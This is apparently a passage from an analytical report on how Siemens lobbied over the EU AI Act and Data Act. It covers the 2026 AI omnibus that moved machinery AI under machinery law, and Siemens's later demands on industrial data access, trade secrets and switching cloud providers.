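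Europe lags most clearly in large general-purpose models, which need enormous computing power. Access to vibration readings from milling machines would not have closed that gap. In industrial AI, where such readings matter, Busch himself described Germany's data as an advantage. His case is more convincing as a warning that Europe could waste this advantage than as an explanation of why it had fallen behind.

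### Replies from civil society and smaller firms

On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the AI Act. Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC were among those who signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work, and asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. They also warned that reopening a law after years of negotiation would itself create legal uncertainty. They argued that even "targeted changes" could grow, pointing to an earlier package of amendments that started as simplification and ended up weakening the EU's sustainability laws.

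Companies were asking for a delay because the standards were late. The signatories' most pointed argument was that industry, which has great influence in the committees that write the standards, was mainly responsible for their lateness. They cited a report on industry's influence by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying and that also signed the letter, so the report is not independent support. Even if the charge were true, a small machine builder that had no part in the committees would still lack a standard to work to. The signatories were concerned with fundamental rights and consumer protection, and did not discuss whether a machine needs to meet both the AI Act and machinery law, the overlap that mattered most to manufacturers.

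Other businesses defended the Data Act. On the day it began to apply, a coalition representing small and medium-sized companies urged the Commission to enforce it in full, according to MLex's *Data Act must be enforced in full, EU business associations say* (2025). Their statement appears to be *European Business Associations Urge Strong and Ambitious Implementation of the Data Act* (2025), which the European DIGITAL SME Alliance coordinated and 18 associations signed. The associations valued the Act because it lets small companies have data sent to a firm of their choice, protects them from unfair contract terms and makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. They blamed lobbying by "Big Tech industry groups" for the pressure to weaken it and did not mention Siemens.

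Half of the 18 associations come from the motor trade, including body shops, parts distributors and makers of garage equipment. Access to data matters to them because an independent garage that cannot read a car's data cannot repair it, and loses the customer to the manufacturer's own network. A maintenance firm that wants to service another company's milling machine is in the same position. The obligation that manufacturers want to remove allows such firms to compete.

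The associations also objected to manufacturers shutting small firms out with "vague references to trade secrets", whereas Siemens had asked for comprehensive protection of trade secrets. Both sides have a point, since detailed readings can reveal how a machine works, and a manufacturer allowed to decide what is secret can withhold almost anything. Both also wanted rules for particular sectors. Siemens wanted them to improve voluntary sharing, while the associations wanted further legislation in some sectors to make the right to data work in practice.

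## The 2026 changes to EU law and what Siemens still asks for

### The Commission's two proposals

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed two amending laws. The Digital Omnibus on AI would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months. The data omnibus would amend the Data Act, data protection law and the rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents.

Neither proposal gave Siemens much of what it wanted. The European Union proposal on AI would have amended the AI Act and an aviation safety regulation, but not the Machinery Regulation. Machine builders would have had more time to meet the requirements of the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, but would still have had to meet both. The data omnibus would let manufacturers withhold trade secrets on one new ground, a high risk that the secrets would reach companies based in or controlled from countries with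 weaker legal protection. It would also ease the rules on switching cloud provider for some older contracts. But factories would keep their right to their machines' data, and manufacturers would still need a contract with the user before using those data themselves.

Busch considered the proposals too limited to ease the burden significantly, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*, which carried his April 2026 interview with Bloomberg.

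### The €1 billion warning

Busch gave the interview at the Hannover Messe, where Siemens was launching its Eigen agent. He said that most of a €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, and that he could not justify to shareholders investing where rules held him back.

Published accounts differ on whether Busch was announcing a decision. The Star reported that most of the money "will be directed" to the United States, but also that Siemens would give priority to the United States and China if the EU did not change its rules. All About Industries, in an article on China as a testing ground for Siemens's industrial AI, wrote that a large part of the money "could" flow to the United States. The conditional version is more plausible because negotiations on the AI omnibus were still open, and Busch could put more pressure on the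 EU if he had not yet committed the money.

It is hard to tell whether Siemens has acted on the warning, because the accounts do not break the sum down by country or year, or show how much it would have spent in the United States anyway. That amount may be large, since Siemens's main AI partners, Microsoft and Nvidia, are American and it has a strategy team in Silicon Valley. Siemens has since added functions to Eigen and continued developing factory robots, but neither shows where it spends the money. In July, the EU met part of Busch's condition by changing the rules for machinery.

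Moving development abroad would not free Siemens from either law, because both apply to products sold in the EU no matter where the manufacturer develops them. The warning makes more sense as a claim that a company may develop industrial AI for customers elsewhere first if European rules make it less profitable in Europe.

### Merz, the seven chief executives and the May agreement

The day before the interview appeared, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in Hanover that his government would push to free industrial AI from an "overly restrictive straitjacket" of EU rules. He had taken this position before, so Busch's warning cannot have prompted it.

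In early May the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint op-ed, *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*. They wanted digital rules to act as "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements", and asked for the contractual freedom to create data spaces, protect intellectual property and use industrial AI without overlapping constraints. Much of the op-ed was about other matters, including looser merger control, more private capital, technology with both civilian and military uses, and a permanent forum for business and political leaders. It did not name the AI Act or the Data Act, or mention machinery.

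The text appeared at a pointed moment, the week after talks between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission had stalled and just before they were due to resume on Wednesday 6 May, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

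The duties for high-risk AI now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The requirement to ensure that staff understand AI has become a duty to take measures to support their understanding.

### The machinery change, step by step

The final text moves machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where rail already was. An AI safety component in a machine can still be classified as high-risk, but the Act no longer imposes its high-risk duties on that component. Little more than the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and the Act's closing provisions still apply to it.

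Similar duties are due to return through machinery law. The EU text requires the Commission to add them to the Machinery Regulation's health and safety requirements by delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act on its own, but the Parliament or the member states can block it within two months, or four if they extend the period. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until there are machinery standards for AI, machine builders can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

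The builder of a milling machine with a hand-detecting camera therefore gains a year and will have one law to follow for the machine's safety. It will probably still have to show that the camera detects gloved hands and works in poor light. It will still need an outside assessment if the camera's model falls under the Machinery Regulation's category for self-evolving safety systems, because the amendment did not change which systems need one. How much work the builder saves depends on a delegated act that the Commission has until 2028 to put in place.

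The factory's duties change more. The AI Act's duties on deployers, such as informing workers before switching on the camera, no longer apply to it, and the Commission does not have to carry them over. Machinery law mainly regulates those who make and sell machines, so these duties may disappear unless workplace safety law or national rules on employee consultation impose the same ones.

The amendment also changes what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for convenience, automation, quality control or better performance no longer qualifies if it has no bearing on safety. But a system still qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the new wording mostly helps with systems whose failure would cause only financial loss. Software that smooths the movement of a vehicle servicing lift, for example, would still be a safety component if a fault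 could drop a car on a mechanic.

### Which Siemens products gain?

The changes mainly benefit AI safety functions in machine tools, robots and production lines, whether Siemens builds them itself or supplies them to a machine builder. As a supplier, Siemens also avoids the AI Act's duty to make a written agreement with the builder, though a builder facing an outside assessment will presumably insist on one anyway. The changes make little difference to the Industrial Copilot and Eigen because they were already unlikely to be high-risk.

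Several other Siemens businesses stay under the AI Act's direct requirements. An AI safety component for a power grid or a water supply is still high-risk, and so is software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour. Medical devices, which Siemens Healthineers makes, remain in Section A, along with radio equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where the laws on these products already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act requirements.

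Siemens may also be able to keep selling existing high-risk systems without meeting the new duties. If it puts the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant deadline, the exemption covers further units of the same type as long as Siemens does not significantly change the design. This is valuable to a company whose products stay on sale for many years. It also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes.

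### Objections to the change

BEUC, Amnesty International and the other signatories of the July 2025 letter had warned that "targeted changes" to the AI Act could grow once the EU reopened it. The machinery amendment, which was not in the Commission's proposal, supports their warning. It was introduced at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an account by a German commission on occupational safety and standards. But reopening the law also made it stricter in places. The final text bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

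The TÜV Association, whose members earn money from testing products, defended uniform rules for high-risk AI across all product groups. It warned that separate rules for each sector would create a gap in regulation and a new patchwork of rules, heise online reported. The delegated act should limit the gap if the Commission finishes it on time. The patchwork is a more lasting problem for companies that sell AI in several sectors, such as Siemens, which could now have to follow machinery law for a robot's vision system and the AI Act for a similar system in a medical scanner.

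Industry replied that the AI Act added a second layer of oversight to products that sectoral law already covered. The EU text gives both sides some support. One recital says the AI Act complements product safety laws "without duplicating them", because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour. Another says the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". The recitals may differ because the Machinery Regulation dealt with safety systems that learn before the AI Act existed.

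### How much did Siemens's lobbying matter?

Siemens helped build pressure for change, but there is stronger evidence of the German government's influence. Merz had publicly made industrial AI his government's cause, and Germany, unlike Siemens, had a vote among the member states that had to approve the law. The Star traced the Commission's original proposals to a push by European and American technology companies as well as member states. The electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI had also asked for separate industrial AI rules for each sector in June 2025.

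Siemens may have influenced the government in private and ZVEI as a member, so these are not fully independent causes. Still, the result does not match Siemens's wishes closely enough to suggest that the company dictated it. Busch had asked for a fundamental revision of the AI Act and got a change for one product group. Siemens had more specific demands of its own on the Data Act, but it had got none of them by the time the AI law passed.

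### The June 2026 paper on the Data Act

Siemens set out those demands in a twelve-page paper dated 22 June 2026. It sent the paper to the Federal Chancellery, Merz's office, on 29 June, according to Lobbyregister's *Digital Omnibus / Änderung der Verordnung (EU) 2023/2854 (Data Act)* (2026). The member states approved the AI omnibus the same day.

**Exclude dealings between companies.** A factory can now demand its machine's readings free of charge and have them sent to a maintenance firm that competes with the manufacturer. Siemens wants to end this right between businesses, so that the factory would get only the access it had negotiated. If the right stays, Siemens wants manufacturers to be able to charge for access. It also sees no need for manufacturers to send data directly to third parties, since the factory could pass it on.

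Siemens argues that companies already share data efficiently by contract and that business markets lack the imbalances of power found in consumer markets. That may be true of a car maker ordering 200 machines, but a workshop with one milling machine has much less bargaining power, especially after it has paid. The garages and other small firms that defended the Data Act in 2025 described this imbalance. Siemens also cites industry data alliances as evidence that contracts work. But it announced its own alliance with machine builders eleven days after the Data Act began to apply, so the alliance is equally evidence that companies can share data voluntarily under the Act.

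The paper is more persuasive about administrative work. A modern train or building may have thousands of sensors, and Siemens says it must check the metadata, scope and secure access for each signal and separate personal from non-personal data. It says this means "millions of discrete reviews" across tens of thousands of products and predicts that manufacturers will install fewer sensors. It gives no costs. One review could presumably cover the same signal in many identical products, so the burden is likely to be heaviest for customised systems.

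**Siemens wants manufacturers to be entitled to use non-personal data without the user's contractual permission.** At present, a machine builder needs the factory's permission by contract to train a maintenance model on a machine's vibration readings. Siemens also wants manufacturers to be allowed to pass such data to third parties for any "legitimate" purpose, which the Act now allows only to fulfil the contract with the user. This would be a serious loss of control for the factory, because spindle load and running hours can reveal how much it produces and when orders are falling.

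Siemens worries that some customers will refuse permission, leaving gaps in the training data. This is a problem for machines already in use, whose sales contracts may not mention AI, but a builder can put the permission in its contracts for new ones. Siemens also says that competitors outside the EU use machine data freely. But an American builder needs the same contract for a machine it sells in Stuttgart, and a German builder does not need it for one it sells in Ohio, so the disadvantage falls on companies that sell mainly in Europe, wherever they are based.

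**Exempt trade secrets.** The manufacturer must now usually share even secret data, under agreed safeguards. Siemens wants data that are secret, or from which someone could derive a secret, to stay with the manufacturer unless it has agreed safeguards with the user and they are in place. Siemens rightly points out that disclosing a secret cannot be undone. But a factory cannot easily judge whether data it has never seen contain a secret, and the proposed wording would replace the paragraphs that require the manufacturer to justify a refusal and let the user take it to an authority. A manufacturer that also sells maintenance would have a strong incentive to interpret "secret" broadly.

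Siemens wants the rules on switching cloud providers lifted for all services between companies or, failing that, limited to basic infrastructure such as rented servers. At a minimum, it wants customised software exempted, whatever the date of the contract. It argues that a provider needs a long contract to recover the cost of adapting software to one customer. The Commission's proposal partly addresses this by allowing proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. Companies that run production on such software, however, worry that they will be unable to leave when the price rises.

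Siemens has a better case for a clearer definition. According to the Commission's guidance, the rules cover only services that a provider can set up quickly and with little effort, but the guidance is not binding, and Siemens wants the limit in the law. Another of its proposals goes much further and would exempt any contract the two sides had negotiated, so providers could avoid the rules by negotiating a few clauses.

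### Are industrial data treated like personal data?

In the April interview Busch called it "complete nonsense" to treat industrial and machine data like personal data. EU law generally treats them differently. Data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves, including the right to object to its use and, in some cases, to have it deleted. The Data Act mainly divides control over machine data between companies, and a factory can sign away much of its control in a sales contract.

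Siemens's June paper makes the bolder claim that the Data Act treats product data "even stricter than personal data". This is correct on one point, the legal grounds for using the data. A company can process personal data on any of six grounds. One of them, legitimate interest, requires neither consent nor a contract, though the company must weigh its interest against the person's rights. A manufacturer can use non-personal machine data only under a contract with the user. It might therefore be able to train a model on some personal data without anyone's agreement, but would need the user's agreement to train one on a machine's bearing temperatures.

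The contrast may soon become sharper. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the member states want data protection law to state that companies may develop AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. That strengthens the case for a second route for machine data, perhaps with a right for the factory to object, but it does not justify taking away the factory's own access.

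### Busch's later interviews and the data omnibus

Busch kept up the criticism after the machinery change. In an August interview with *Welt am Sonntag*, he said the EU might need two years to pass an AI Act or a Data Act, during which AI models could advance six or eight times. "We always lag behind," he said, according to Südostschweiz's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026), though the AI omnibus had just taken eight months. His point also applies more to rules about a particular technology than to rules about harm, since a machine must not cut off a hand however its software works. In the same interview, he attributed part of Europe's trade trouble with China to strong Chinese engineers and the rapid adoption of AI there, which European deregulation alone would not match.

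By 23 November, Siemens's chief executive was calling the AI race "the final". Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* reported that he again warned about European regulation and marvelled at the pace of innovation in China, but saw industrial AI as a once-in-a-century opportunity for Germany and Europe.

Siemens's remaining demands depend on the data omnibus, which is moving slowly. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this position includes protection for trade secrets. Parliament was expected to settle its own position in February 2027, after which Parliament, the member states and the Commission would have to negotiate the final text.

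That date now looks doubtful. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, a report by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, said Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. The confederation and its Nordic counterparts are seeking seven amendments of their own. Meanwhile, the Data Act applies as enacted.
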